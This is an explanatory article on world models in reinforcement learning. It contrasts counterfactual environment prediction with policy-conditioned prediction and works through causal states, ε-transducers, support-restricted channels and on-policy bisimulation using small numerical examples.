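# Counterfactual world models and policy-conditioned prediction

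## What is the difference between predicting an environment and predicting it under a policy?

In machine learning and cognitive science, a world model is an internal simulator that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, particularly in response to the agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, on which they can try out an action before taking it. The term now covers video generators, robot simulators and the planning components of game-playing programs, and the team finds no consensus on what a world model should predict.

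Much of that disagreement is about whether to predict pixels, rewards or hidden states. Predictions also differ in which actions they have to hold for. A counterfactual world model has to be right about what follows any sequence of actions, including sequences the agent would never produce, while policy-conditioned prediction has to be right only about what follows the actions that a particular policy produces. The contrast in this form comes from Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that it precedes any choice of variables to predict.

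### The driver at the bend

A driver takes the same road home every evening and always brakes at a certain bend. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act well over a series of steps, she is called the agent, and the car, road surface, weather and other traffic make up the environment. At each step she takes an action, either braking or holding her speed, and the environment returns an observation, either that the car keeps its lane or that it slides. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

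A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The driver's policy assigns probability 1 to braking whenever the history ends at the bend, so it is deterministic there. A dashboard camera that also logged the pedals would record an interaction trace, the sequence of actions and observations that driver and road produce together. Few real agents consult the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the agent an internal state that each new observation updates, and the policy maps that state to an action.

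The road responds the same way to a given pedal, whoever presses it. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) accordingly defines the interface between agent and environment as a collection of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each sequence of actions, without reference to how the agent works inside. Baltieri and colleagues call the same kind of object the environment channel. In engineering, a channel is anything that takes an input and returns an output with some probability. Here the input is a sequence of actions and the output is a sequence of observations.

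### Three predictions about the same moment

Here h is the history, a is an action and o is the observation that follows it. The policy is π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h.

The environment prediction concerns the next observation, given the history and a supplied action:

μ(o ‖ h, a)

The double bar marks what someone supplies as an input rather than observes. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) uses it the same way, with a single bar for conditioning on an event and a double bar for intervening to take an action.

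The averaged prediction concerns the next observation given the history alone. Since no action is specified, each possible action counts in proportion to how often the policy takes it:

P^π(o | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) μ(o ‖ h, a)

The joint prediction concerns the next action and observation as a pair:

P^π(a, o | h) = π(a | h) μ(o ‖ h, a)

Suppose the car slides on the bend 2 per cent of the time after braking and 30 per cent after holding speed. We can use these invented numbers to compare our driver with two less careful ones.

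| Probability at the bend | Always brakes | Brakes 9 times in 10 | Brakes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: slide, braking supplied | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Environment: slide, holding supplied | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Averaged: slide | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| Joint: brakes and slides | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Joint: brakes and keeps lane | 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.49 |
| Joint: holds and slides | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
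| Joint: holds and keeps lane | 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The environment rows are the same in every column, and all the other rows change with the driver. Suppose someone watches only the careful driver and reports that cars slide there one time in fifty. That averaged prediction is correct for her, but it is too low by a factor of eight for the driver who brakes half the time, even though the road is the same.

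The same arithmetic extends to whole traces. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds the probability of a history by multiplying along it, one factor from the policy and one from the environment at every step:

P^π(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) μ(oₜ ‖ hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history just before step t. The result is the joint process, the stochastic process that a policy and an environment generate together. Changing the driver changes every π in the product but leaves every μ the same. Baltieri and colleagues treat the environment channel and the joint process as separate things to model, and add a third, the agent channel, which predicts actions from observations. They don't need to model the averaged prediction separately, because summing the joint process over actions gives it.

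The averaged and joint predictions are explicitly policy-conditioned, since π appears in the formula. A model that makes the environment prediction can be policy-conditioned too. Suppose a model takes the pedal as an input and outputs 0.02 for braking and an arbitrary number for holding speed. It is perfect if it only has to be correct for the careful driver. So whether a model is counterfactual depends on the range of actions over which its output has to be correct, not just on whether it takes the action as an input.

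### Inputs that never occur

It might seem that anyone who had the joint process could get the environment prediction back by division:

μ(o ‖ h, a) = P^π(a, o | h) / π(a | h)

This works for the driver who brakes nine times in ten. Her probability of holding her speed and sliding is 0.03, and her probability of holding her speed is 0.1, so the ratio is the 0.30 in the table. For the driver who always brakes, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is 0/0, so the ordinary conditional probability of a slide given that she held her speed is undefined.

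The environment channel still specifies how the road responds to an unbraked car. A channel treats the action as the argument of a function, and the function that squares a number has a value at 7 even if nobody ever puts 7 into it. Baltieri and colleagues write in an appendix that the supplied input is "not necessarily an event of positive probability". *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which concerns a mathematical idealisation of a planning agent, uses the same construction. Its environments take a sequence of actions and return a distribution over what the agent perceives (strictly a semimeasure, whose total may be less than one). The paper warns that such an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

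The gap is harmless in ordinary probability theory. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) makes the usual remark that a conditional probability may be ill-defined at some values without causing trouble, since those values occur with probability zero. This is enough for someone forecasting the driver's evening, but less so for the driver if she wonders whether she needs to brake, because she then has to predict what would happen if she didn't.

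A supported action is one that the policy takes with positive probability after the given history. Braking is supported for all three drivers, but holding speed is supported for only two. The difference grows quickly over several steps. Ten bends with two possible actions at each allow 1,024 action sequences. The driver who always brakes produces only one of these, while the environment channel assigns a distribution over observations for each of the 1,024.

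Supplying an action also differs from observing one even when every probability is positive. Suppose the driver pulls over after the bend if the car has slid, and otherwise drives on. Learning that she pulled over tells us that the car slid, so in the joint process the later action is evidence about the earlier observation. If we instead supply the sequence "brake, then pull over" to the environment channel, the probability of a slide at the bend stays at 0.02, because later actions have no effect on what has already happened. Rosas and colleagues call a channel anticipation-free if any two action sequences that agree up to some step give the same distribution of observations up to that step. This property allows μ to work one step at a time, without reference to future actions.

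### Learning about one policy from another

The policy that interacts with the environment to generate data can differ from the policy being studied. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the first the behaviour policy and the second the target policy. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Off-policy methods can use human demonstrations or the logs of an older controller, but they tend to be more complicated and can be less stable in training.

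The table allows a small piece of off-policy prediction. Suppose we have traces from the driver who brakes nine times in ten and want the rate of slides for the one who brakes half the time. Divide each joint probability by the behaviour policy's probability of the action, multiply by the target policy's, and add:

0.018 × (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.03 × (0.5 / 0.1) = 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16

This agrees with the table. The same calculation fails on the traces of the driver who always brakes, because the second term again contains 0/0. Off-policy prediction of this kind therefore needs support only for the actions that the target policy takes. A counterfactual world model meets a stronger requirement because it gives μ for every action, which is enough to compute the averaged and joint predictions for any policy.

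### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

"Counterfactual" here refers to how the environment would respond to arbitrary actions, whether or not the agent ever takes them. Baltieri and colleagues use the word this way, as does *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, where a counterfactual query concerns a course of action different from the one in the data. An example is what a car would do at a bend if the driver held her speed.

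An individual counterfactual concerns one episode that has already happened, such as whether a driver's car would have slid on wet leaves in a gust of wind last Tuesday if she had held her speed. To answer it, we use the observed outcome to infer Tuesday's chance events, then keep them fixed. The environment channel instead averages over all the chance events that were possible given the history.

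Schulte and Poupart (2024) call the two questions what-if queries and hindsight queries in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. A footballer who asks "what if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" is making a what-if query, which becomes a hindsight query if she adds that she failed to score. Even a perfect environment channel can leave hindsight queries unanswered, as an example in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows. Let U be a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One action's outcome is U in both of two possible worlds, while the other action's outcome is U in the first world and 1 − U in the second. Each action's outcome is uniformly distributed in both worlds, so their environment channels are identical. But if the first action has just produced 0.9, the other would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

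Some recent papers use "counterfactual" in a different sense from the one adopted here. *Counterfactual World Models* reserves its title phrase for models of individual counterfactuals. So do *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026), which requires such a model to take the observed transition as an extra input, and *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), which is about robot manipulation. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) objects on similar grounds to developers' claims about driving simulators. In one of its episodes, a red car comes out of a side street. Given only the footage from before that moment and a new trajectory for the camera car, a simulator produces a future in which the red car never emerges. The simulator fails to predict what would have happened in that episode, but it may still be right about what tends to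 follow the new trajectory, which is what "counterfactual" refers to here.

### How the predictions come apart

Yang and colleagues prove that a prediction from traces matches the environment's response to a supplied action if the recorded history h contains everything on which the policy based its choice. Let do(a) denote an intervention, an action set from outside, so that the choice carries no evidence about hidden facts. Under this condition, the probability of the next state given h and an observed a equals its probability given h and do(a), for every supported action. The product formulas above implicitly assume this condition.

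One reason the two predictions can differ is that the policy never takes some actions. The careful driver always brakes, so the traces fit a road where an unbraked car slides 30 per cent of the time as well as they fit one where it never slides. Yang and colleagues note that a deterministic policy gives no evidence about the alternatives to the actions it chooses, even when there are no hidden influences.

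The agent may also take an action for reasons that the model cannot see. Schulte and Poupart describe a system that learns to drive from demonstrations. It receives the positions and speeds of the other cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the demonstrator also reacted to. The tail light is a confounder because it influences both the demonstrator's braking and what happens next, so braking is associated in the data with trouble that it did not cause. The action is supported, so the division by π(a | h) is defined, but the result is wrong for a supplied action. More data from the same demonstrator will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

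## How much must a model remember to answer for any action?

The environment prediction μ(o ‖ h, a) depends on the whole history h, which grows by one action and one observation at every step. Rosas and colleagues prove that the full history works as a model of any environment channel, and they compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. A practical model has to discard most of the history. How much it can discard without losing accuracy depends on which predictions it has to make.

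### Histories that make no difference

Suppose our driver reaches the bend on two evenings, having stopped for petrol on one of them. If the chance of a slide at this bend and every later one is the same on both evenings, whatever she does with the pedals, then a model of the road can treat the two histories as one. If it rained on only one of the evenings, the model probably has to keep the histories separate.

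A causal state is a class of histories that give the same predictions for a specified set of futures. The term comes from computational mechanics, a field that measures how much of its past a process has to store. "Causal" here doesn't imply an intervention. Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give the example of a channel that outputs the input it received one step earlier. However long its histories are, they fall into two causal states, one for a last input of 0 and one for a last input of 1.

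The definition leaves open which futures to compare, and the choice can change the answer. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2004) construct a system with two actions, a and b, that passes through one of three hidden conditions at every second step. Action a gives one observation in condition 1 and another in conditions 2 and 3. Action b singles out condition 2 in the same way. A model that only had to predict what follows a could merge the histories that lead to conditions 2 and 3, but it would then mispredict what follows b. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the system returns to its starting condition after each visit. Singh and colleagues use this system to show that no single sequence of actions, however long, separates all the histories a complete model must keep apart.

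### Three ways to group the same histories

Baltieri and colleagues apply the definition to three sets of futures. Let A⁺ and O⁺ stand for sequences of future actions and observations. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same environment causal state if they give the same predictions of observations under every sequence of actions:

P(O⁺ ‖ h, A⁺) = P(O⁺ ‖ h′, A⁺) for every A⁺

They belong to the same agent causal state if they give the same predictions of actions under every sequence of observations:

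P(A⁺ ‖ h, O⁺) = P(A⁺ ‖ h′, O⁺) for every O⁺

Here A⁺ starts one step later than O⁺, since each observation is the input for the action that follows it. Finally, the histories belong to the same joint causal state if they give the same predictions of what the agent and environment will do together:

P^π(A⁺, O⁺ | h) = P^π(A⁺, O⁺ | h′)

The joint condition has no "for every" because the policy produces the actions, and an action it never takes has probability zero on both sides. Suppose fallen leaves make an unbraked car more likely to slide at the bend, but leave the chance at 2 per cent for a braked car and affect nothing else. For a driver who always brakes, histories with and without leaves belong to the same joint causal state but to different environment causal states, because the environment condition also covers not braking.

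### The smallest model of each kind

Each grouping gives a model whose states are the classes of histories. For each state and action, an environment model of this kind lists the probability of every observation and the state that follows it. The current state, action and observation determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. It holds because two histories with the same predictions for all futures also have the same predictions for futures that begin with a particular action and observation, so they remain equivalent when that pair is added to both.

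A model built this way for a channel is called an ε-transducer, and one built for a process without inputs is called an ε-machine. Baltieri and colleagues therefore model the environment and the agent each as an ε-transducer, and the joint process as an ε-machine.

Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest grouping of histories that predicts a channel's output as well as the full history does. Roughly, their argument is that no group in an equally predictive grouping can mix histories from two causal states, because it would have to give a single prediction where two different ones are correct. Every group therefore lies inside one causal state, so there are at least as many groups as causal states. They also show that any equally predictive grouping of the same size is the ε-transducer under different labels. Both results ignore sets of histories with probability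 zero.

Rosas and colleagues extend the comparison to models that don't start from a grouping of histories. They call a model predictive if its state carries no information about future observations beyond what the history already contains. For example, two engineers might assume different hidden machinery behind the same channel, but if each tracks Bayesian beliefs about that machinery, both models are predictive. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states that behave alike always reduces a predictive model to the ε-transducer, so both engineers would end up with the same states. The ε-transducer is therefore the minimal predictive model of a channel, though models that aren't predictive can be smaller.

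Barnett and Crutchfield also explain why a channel's causal states must be defined given the future inputs. If inputs and outputs both vary, comparing futures requires a particular source of inputs. When the channel is an environment, that source is the agent's policy. Changing the policy leaves the environment's ε-transducer the same but may require rebuilding the ε-machine of the joint process.

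In physics, the construction dates back to 1989, when Crutchfield and Young introduced ε-machines for processes without inputs. Crutchfield formalised a version with inputs in 1994. That version assumed unifilarity, which Barnett and Crutchfield later derived.

### Tests as a description of state

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached much the same idea in a different way. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed describing a system's state by what would happen in a few experiments on it. They call each experiment a test, a term from Rivest and Schapire's earlier work on deterministic systems. A test is a finite sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if someone takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate those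 of all other tests.

One example is a line of five positions with two actions. "Float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system is already at that end when it is reset, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A model that stores only the last ten or the last hundred steps can't reproduce these probabilities exactly, because they depend on the number of floats since the last reset, however long ago that was.

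Singh and colleagues arrange all such predictions in an infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix, with a row for each history and a column for each test. Two histories belong to the same environment causal state when their rows are identical. The rank of the matrix is the number of columns needed to produce all the others by weighted sums, and the tests for those columns are called core tests. A matrix of finite rank can have infinitely many distinct rows. The float-and-reset system has infinitely many causal states but rank 5, so a model can track it exactly with the predictions of five core tests. Two tests are enough if the model can combine their predictions nonlinearly.

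Littman and colleagues prove that the number of core tests never exceeds the number of hidden states in the smallest ordinary hidden-state model. They leave open how to learn the predictions from data, which is harder when the agent's own behaviour determines which tests it runs.

### A hidden bit that can be reset or held

Baltieri and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, a sensor reads the bit. We assume here that the sensor is wrong with probability 0.1.

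Let p be the probability that the bit is 1, given the history. If the next action is a hold, the sensor reads 1 either because the bit is 1 and the reading is right or because the bit is 0 and the reading is wrong:

P(read 1 ‖ h, hold) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The chance of reading 1 after a hold rises steadily with p, so two histories with different beliefs always give different predictions for a hold. They give the same prediction for a reset, because the chance of reading 1 is then 0.5 whatever p was.

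Now suppose the action was a hold and the sensor did read 1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The odds are easier to follow. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = 9 × p / (1 − p)

so each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9, and by the same reasoning each reading of 0 multiplies them by 1/9. A reset brings the odds back to 1, after which its own reading moves them to 9 or 1/9. If there have been n readings since the last reset, including the one that came with it, and k of them were 1, the odds are

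9ᵏ × (1/9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 9²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

The exponent 2k − n is the surplus of 1s over 0s. The order of the readings doesn't matter, and neither does anything that happened before the reset.

| Surplus of 1s | Odds that the bit is 1 | Belief p | Chance that a hold reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/81 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| −1 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
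| 3 | 729 | 0.9986 | 0.8989 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 0.99985 | 0.8999 |

No value in the last column repeats, however far we extend the table, and a long enough run of holds can reach any surplus. Every whole-number surplus is therefore a separate environment causal state, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

Capping the count at 3 barely changes the prediction for the next reading (0.8989 instead of 0.8999), but it can cause a large error a few steps later. Suppose ten readings of 1 are followed by three readings of 0. The true surplus is 7, and the next hold reads 1 with probability 0.9 to six decimal places. A counter capped at 3 would have fallen to 0, giving a probability of 0.5. The capped counter would usually do well, because when the bit is almost certainly 1, three wrong readings in a row have a probability of only about one in a thousand. Exact prediction requires an unbounded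 count, but a model that can tolerate occasional errors needs far fewer states.

An environment can also be simple even when its predictive model needs infinitely many states. The hidden bit has two values, and a simulator with those two states reproduces the channel exactly. The simulator isn't a predictive model in the sense of Rosas and colleagues, because the bit carries information about future readings that no history contains. An agent has to infer the bit, which a simulator can set. The system-dynamics matrix has rank 2, with "hold and read 1" and "hold and read 0" as possible core tests. Their predictions add up to 1, so an agent can track the environment with a single number if it can store that number with unlimited precision.

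Other channels also have infinite ε-transducers. Barnett and Crutchfield describe one with two hidden states, in which the readings don't always reveal which state comes next.

### A controller that holds at most twice

Baltieri and colleagues connect this environment to a deterministic controller with three modes, α, β and γ. In mode α, the controller resets the bit and moves to β. In mode β, it holds, then moves to γ if the sensor reads 1 or returns to α if it reads 0. In mode γ, it holds again and returns to α, so it never holds more than twice in a row.

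The agent model for this controller has three causal states, one for each mode, because each mode responds differently to the next observation and nothing else in the history affects the controller's behaviour. After that observation, the controller will hold if it is in α and reset if it is in γ, whatever the sensor reads. If it is in β, it will hold or reset depending on the reading.

We can find the joint causal states by following the loop from a reset. The sensor reads 1 or 0 with equal probability, leaving the controller in β with a belief of 0.9 or 0.1, respectively. The controller then holds. If its belief is 0.9, the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.82, which raises the belief to 81/82, or about 0.988. If its belief is 0.1, the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.18, which raises the belief to 0.5. In both cases, a reading of 1 sends the controller to γ and a reading of 0 sends it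 back to α. In γ the controller holds again, with a probability of about 0.89 or 0.5 of reading 1, and then returns to α.

| Joint state | Readings since the reset | Belief p | Next action | Chance of reading 1 | Next state after 1 | Next state after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | any that end the cycle | no longer matters | reset | 0.5 | β1 | β0 |
| β1 | 1 | 0.9 | hold | 0.82 | γ11 | α |
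| β0 | 0 | 0.1 | hold | 0.18 | γ01 | α |
| γ11 | 1, 1 | 0.988 | hold | 0.89 | α | α |
| γ01 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | hold | 0.5 | α | α |

The joint model has five causal states, the agent model three, and the environment model infinitely many. In the joint model, state α differs from the other four because its next action is a reset. Those four give different chances of reading 1, so no two of them can merge. The belief held in α can take several values, but the joint model doesn't need to store it because the reset is about to erase it.

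A learner that saw only traces from this loop could predict them perfectly with the five states in the table. But it could not represent the outcome of a third hold after two readings of 1, because the controller always resets at that point. Baltieri and colleagues conclude more generally that a compact representation learned from an agent's own traces may describe the joint process without describing how the environment responds to other actions. A researcher who finds such a representation inside a trained network therefore has to establish which of the three predictions its states support.

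Barnett and Crutchfield measure memory by the average information in the current state as well as by the number of states. This average depends on how often each state occurs, and therefore on the inputs. For example, one of their channels outputs 1 only when its current and previous inputs are both 0, so it has to store the previous input. The average is one bit when the inputs are fair coin tosses and zero when every input is 1, because the channel then stays in one state.

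The same measure gives a finite answer for our environment. The three-mode controller keeps the surplus between −2 and 3, and given how often each value occurs, the surplus carries about 2.5 bits on average. The joint model's five states carry about 2.1 bits. Running the environment model alongside this controller therefore takes little memory. The model needs infinitely many states only because some other controller might keep holding.

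### Why the joint states do not follow from the other two

The size of the joint model cannot be calculated from the sizes of the environment and agent models. Two simpler controllers show this. The first always resets, and the second tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to reset or hold. Neither uses its observations or its past, so each has a single agent causal state, and the environment is the same for both. Under the first controller, every reading is a fresh coin toss, so the joint model has one state. The second controller can hold for any number of steps in a row, so the joint model has to track the whole surplus and has infinitely many states.

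The groupings themselves don't fit inside one another either. With the three-mode controller, the readings 1, 1, 0 leave a surplus of 1, and so does a single reading of 1 straight after a reset. The two histories belong to the same environment causal state. But the controller is about to reset in one case and hold in the other, so their joint states are α and β1. Conversely, the readings 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 both lead to α, although their surpluses are −2 and 3. (The relation becomes simpler if the environment model has to answer only for supported actions, as Baltieri and colleagues also prove.)

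They do obtain an upper bound under an extra condition. Pair the current environment causal state with the current agent causal state. The condition is that this pair contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the joint future. The two channels must also agree about the timing of actions and observations and form a stationary joint process when connected, and the pairs that occur must have well-defined transitions. Then

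joint states ≤ pairs that occur ≤ environment states × agent states

This holds for the same reason that causal states are minimal. If the pairs predict the joint future as well as the full history does, each pair must lie inside a single joint causal state, so there can't be more joint causal states than pairs.

For the three-mode controller, the product is infinite, so the bound is not useful. Counting the pairs that occur is more informative. Mode β occurs with a surplus of −1 or 1, mode γ with 0 or 2, and mode α with −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3, which makes nine pairs. The five pairs that involve α merge into one joint state because a reset is coming, and the other four remain separate, so there are again five joint states.

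The bound can fail when the agent and environment share something that neither channel records. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin at each step, shows the result to the sensor, and also sends it to the agent over a private wire. The agent ignores the sensor and copies the result from the wire as its next action. If we supply the actions, the observations are fair coin tosses, so the environment has one causal state. If we supply the observations, the actions are also fair coin tosses, so the agent has one causal state too. In the joint process, each action repeats the observation before it, so a joint model must store the last observation. That takes two states, but the product of the other two counts is one. The coin is a confounder, and the pair of causal states does not capture the correlation it creates.

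## Which part of the environment does the interaction itself determine?

Suppose we know the joint process exactly, meaning we know the probability P^π(a, o | h) of each next action and observation after every history h that can occur. If we still can't work something out about the environment, more data of the same kind won't help. Barnett and Crutchfield remark that a joint process determines the channel inside it only if the inputs meet certain requirements, which they leave to later work. A policy that never takes some actions clearly doesn't meet them, but its joint process still determines part of the channel, and Baltieri and colleagues work out which part.

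### Dividing out the policy

To find the response to an action a after history h, we first add up the joint probabilities over observations:

q(a | h) = Σₒ P^π(a, o | h)

This sum is the probability that the policy takes a. If it is positive, the action is supported, and dividing P^π(a, o | h) by q(a | h) gives the probability of observation o, as before. If it is zero, the model outputs a special symbol ⊥, meaning "undefined", and keeps outputting it whatever actions follow. All histories that contain ⊥ therefore give the same predictions, so they form one causal state, the sink, which no action can leave.

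For the driver who always brakes, supplying "brake" at the bend gives a slide with probability 0.02, and supplying "hold speed" gives ⊥.

Baltieri and colleagues call the result the support-restricted environment channel. Barnett and Crutchfield construct ε-transducers only for channels that have an output for every input sequence. Adding ⊥ makes the restricted channel meet this condition, so it has a smallest predictive model, as the full environment channel does. We call this model's states other than the sink its ordinary states.

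If there is no confounder, the restricted channel contains everything the interaction determines about the environment. When the same policy is connected to two environments that respond alike to every supported action, all the factors in the product formula are equal, and so are the joint processes. Conversely, if the joint processes are equal, the division gives the same restricted channel for both environments. For instance, the three-mode controller from the previous section never resets twice in a row, so its traces would have the same probabilities if the environment's sensor jammed at 1 on a second consecutive reset.

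### Why the joint model is enough

The factorisation theorem of Baltieri and colleagues says that two histories in the same joint causal state are always in the same restricted state. Each ordinary restricted state is therefore a merger of one or more joint states, and

restricted states ≤ joint states + 1

where the extra one is the sink.

The proof compares two histories with the same joint predictions, one step at a time. Every next action-observation pair has the same probability after either history, so both have the same supported actions and the same quotients. An unsupported action sends both histories to the sink, after which they agree. If the action is supported and observation o follows, then by unifilarity the two histories still share a joint causal state once the pair is added to each. By induction, the argument extends to action sequences of any length.

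A second result, the reconstruction theorem, gives the transitions. We can find how the restricted model responds to an action by taking any joint state inside the current restricted state and dividing as above. When an observation follows, we find the next joint state and move to the restricted state that contains it. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the choice of joint state makes no difference, so the joint model determines the whole restricted model.

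The restricted model merges joint states that differ only in how often the policy takes its supported actions. Suppose a driver brakes 90% of the time if she has stopped for petrol and 50% of the time if she hasn't, and the stop has no effect on the road. A joint model must distinguish the two kinds of history to predict whether she brakes. The restricted model merges them because the division gives 0.02 for braking and 0.30 for holding speed in both cases.

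The restricted model still records which actions have probability zero. Baltieri and colleagues describe restricted models as generally simpler than full ones, but this record can make them larger. Suppose the observations are fair coin tosses whatever the agent does, and the agent alternates between two actions. The full environment model has one state. The restricted model has three, two to track which action is due and one sink.

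Both theorems assume finitely many actions and observations. A driver who chooses a steering angle from a continuous range may assign probability zero to each exact angle, and the definition above would then send every query to the sink. The theorems also assume a stationary joint process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time. This excludes an agent whose policy changes as it learns.

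### Six states for the reset-and-hold controller

The environment with the hidden bit has infinitely many causal states, and the joint process with the three-mode controller has five. We can apply the division to each of those five.

| State | Supply a reset | Supply a hold |
|---|---|---|
| α | reads 1 with probability 0.5 | ⊥ |
| β1 | ⊥ | reads 1 with probability 0.82 |
| β0 | ⊥ | reads 1 with probability 0.18 |
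| γ11 | ⊥ | reads 1 with probability 0.89 |
| γ01 | ⊥ | reads 1 with probability 0.5 |
| sink | ⊥ | ⊥ |

No two rows are the same, so nothing merges and the restricted model has six states.

Starting from α, the sequence "reset, reset" fails at the second action. The sequence "reset, hold, hold, hold" always fails by the fourth, since the controller never holds more than twice in a row. The sequence "reset, hold, hold" fails unless the first hold reads 1, because only then does the controller hold a second time. The first hold reads 1 half the time, so the model outputs ⊥ at the last step with probability 0.5.

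Some of the failed queries have easy answers in the full model. A reset gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.5 at any moment, and the joint process contains this number at α. We could fill in the missing entries for resets by assuming that resets always work the same way. But the jammed sensor example shows that this is an extra assumption about the environment, which no trace from this controller could confirm or refute.

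### What a little exploration changes

The six-state model depends on the controller never departing from its routine. Suppose instead that a policy gives every action a positive probability after every history, however small. Then no query leads to ⊥, and for every action

P^π(a, o | h) / q(a | h) = π(a | h) μ(o ‖ h, a) / π(a | h) = μ(o ‖ h, a)

The policy cancels out. On ordinary histories the restricted channel is now the full environment channel, so the two have the same causal states. By the factorisation theorem, the joint model therefore has at least as many states as the full environment model.

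If the three-mode controller takes the wrong action with a small probability δ at each step, while its mode still changes with the readings as before, it occasionally holds in α when it should have reset. Enough of these errors can produce a run of holds of any length, so the surplus of 1s over 0s has no limit. The restricted model then goes from five ordinary states to infinitely many, and so does the joint model.

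Most of these states hardly ever occur. Each cycle of the controller starts with a reset and lasts at most three steps, so if the last three actions were all as intended, the mode and the surplus form one of the nine pairs that occur without errors. With δ = 0.001, this happens at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

The average memory also stays small. The joint states carry about 2.1 bits when δ is zero but approach 2.8 bits as δ tends to zero, because histories that merge in α at δ = 0 must stay separate when δ is nonzero. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel with infinitely many causal states that carry only about 2.71 bits on average, because the probabilities of the states fall off quickly.

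Two of the histories that separate in α have surpluses of −2 and 3. The controller resets with probability 1 − δ, after which their futures are the same, so their joint predictions for any future event differ by at most δ. But if someone supplies a hold, the chance of reading 1 is 0.11 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, however small δ is. The difference between the histories therefore matters a great deal for planning a hold, even when δ is small enough to make it negligible for forecasting traces.

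Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, study this kind of sensitivity in processes without inputs. They measure how differently two states behave on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, two people toss coins until each gets tails. If one coin becomes slightly biased, the distance between the states rises only slightly from 0. In another, both coins always land heads, until one of them acquires a tiny chance of tails. The distance jumps to 1, because that coin is now certain to show tails eventually. Our controller's joint predictions change gradually, as with the slightly biased coin, but its restricted environment model jumps. A state count of six is therefore a fact about a policy with exact zeros, and it doesn't carry over to one that is merely very predictable. (With finite data, an action of very low probability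 also leaves its quotient poorly estimated.)

### Comparing states under a policy's own actions

Reinforcement learning has another way of restricting comparisons to what a policy does. Two states of an environment are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, objects that this definition considers even "pathologically bad" actions. His on-policy bisimulation averages each state's rewards and transitions over the policy's actions, then compares the averages. He also defines a distance between states on this basis and proves that two states' expected future rewards under the policy differ by at most that distance. *MICo* (2021) likewise warns that ordinary bisimulation may be a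 poor guide to how similarly two states behave under an arbitrary policy.

Baltieri and colleagues note that on-policy bisimulation resembles their restricted models, but it averages over the policy's actions and so discards information that a restricted model keeps. Suppose action a earns 1 and action b earns 0 in one state, the rewards are reversed in another, and both actions lead to the same next state from either one. For a policy that chooses between a and b with a fair coin, the average reward is 0.5 in both states, so they are on-policy bisimilar. A restricted model that counts the reward as part of the observation separates them, because it specifies the reward for each action. So on-policy bisimulation can still differ from ordinary bisimulation when the policy gives every action a positive probability, even though the restricted model is then the same as the full one.

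The merger is harmless for predicting the coin-tosser's reward, which is what Castro's theorem covers, but it is a serious fault when choosing between a and b. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example, in which the policy takes different actions in two states at distance 0. They propose comparing individual actions before averaging, which separates the two states.

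### Reading a network's internal states

Some networks are designed to learn a grouping of states that depends on the policy. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a method that trains an encoder, the part of the network that compresses what the agent sees. Training aims to make the distance between two internal codes match the on-policy distance between the states they represent. This objective does not reward the encoder for preserving differences that only untaken actions would reveal.

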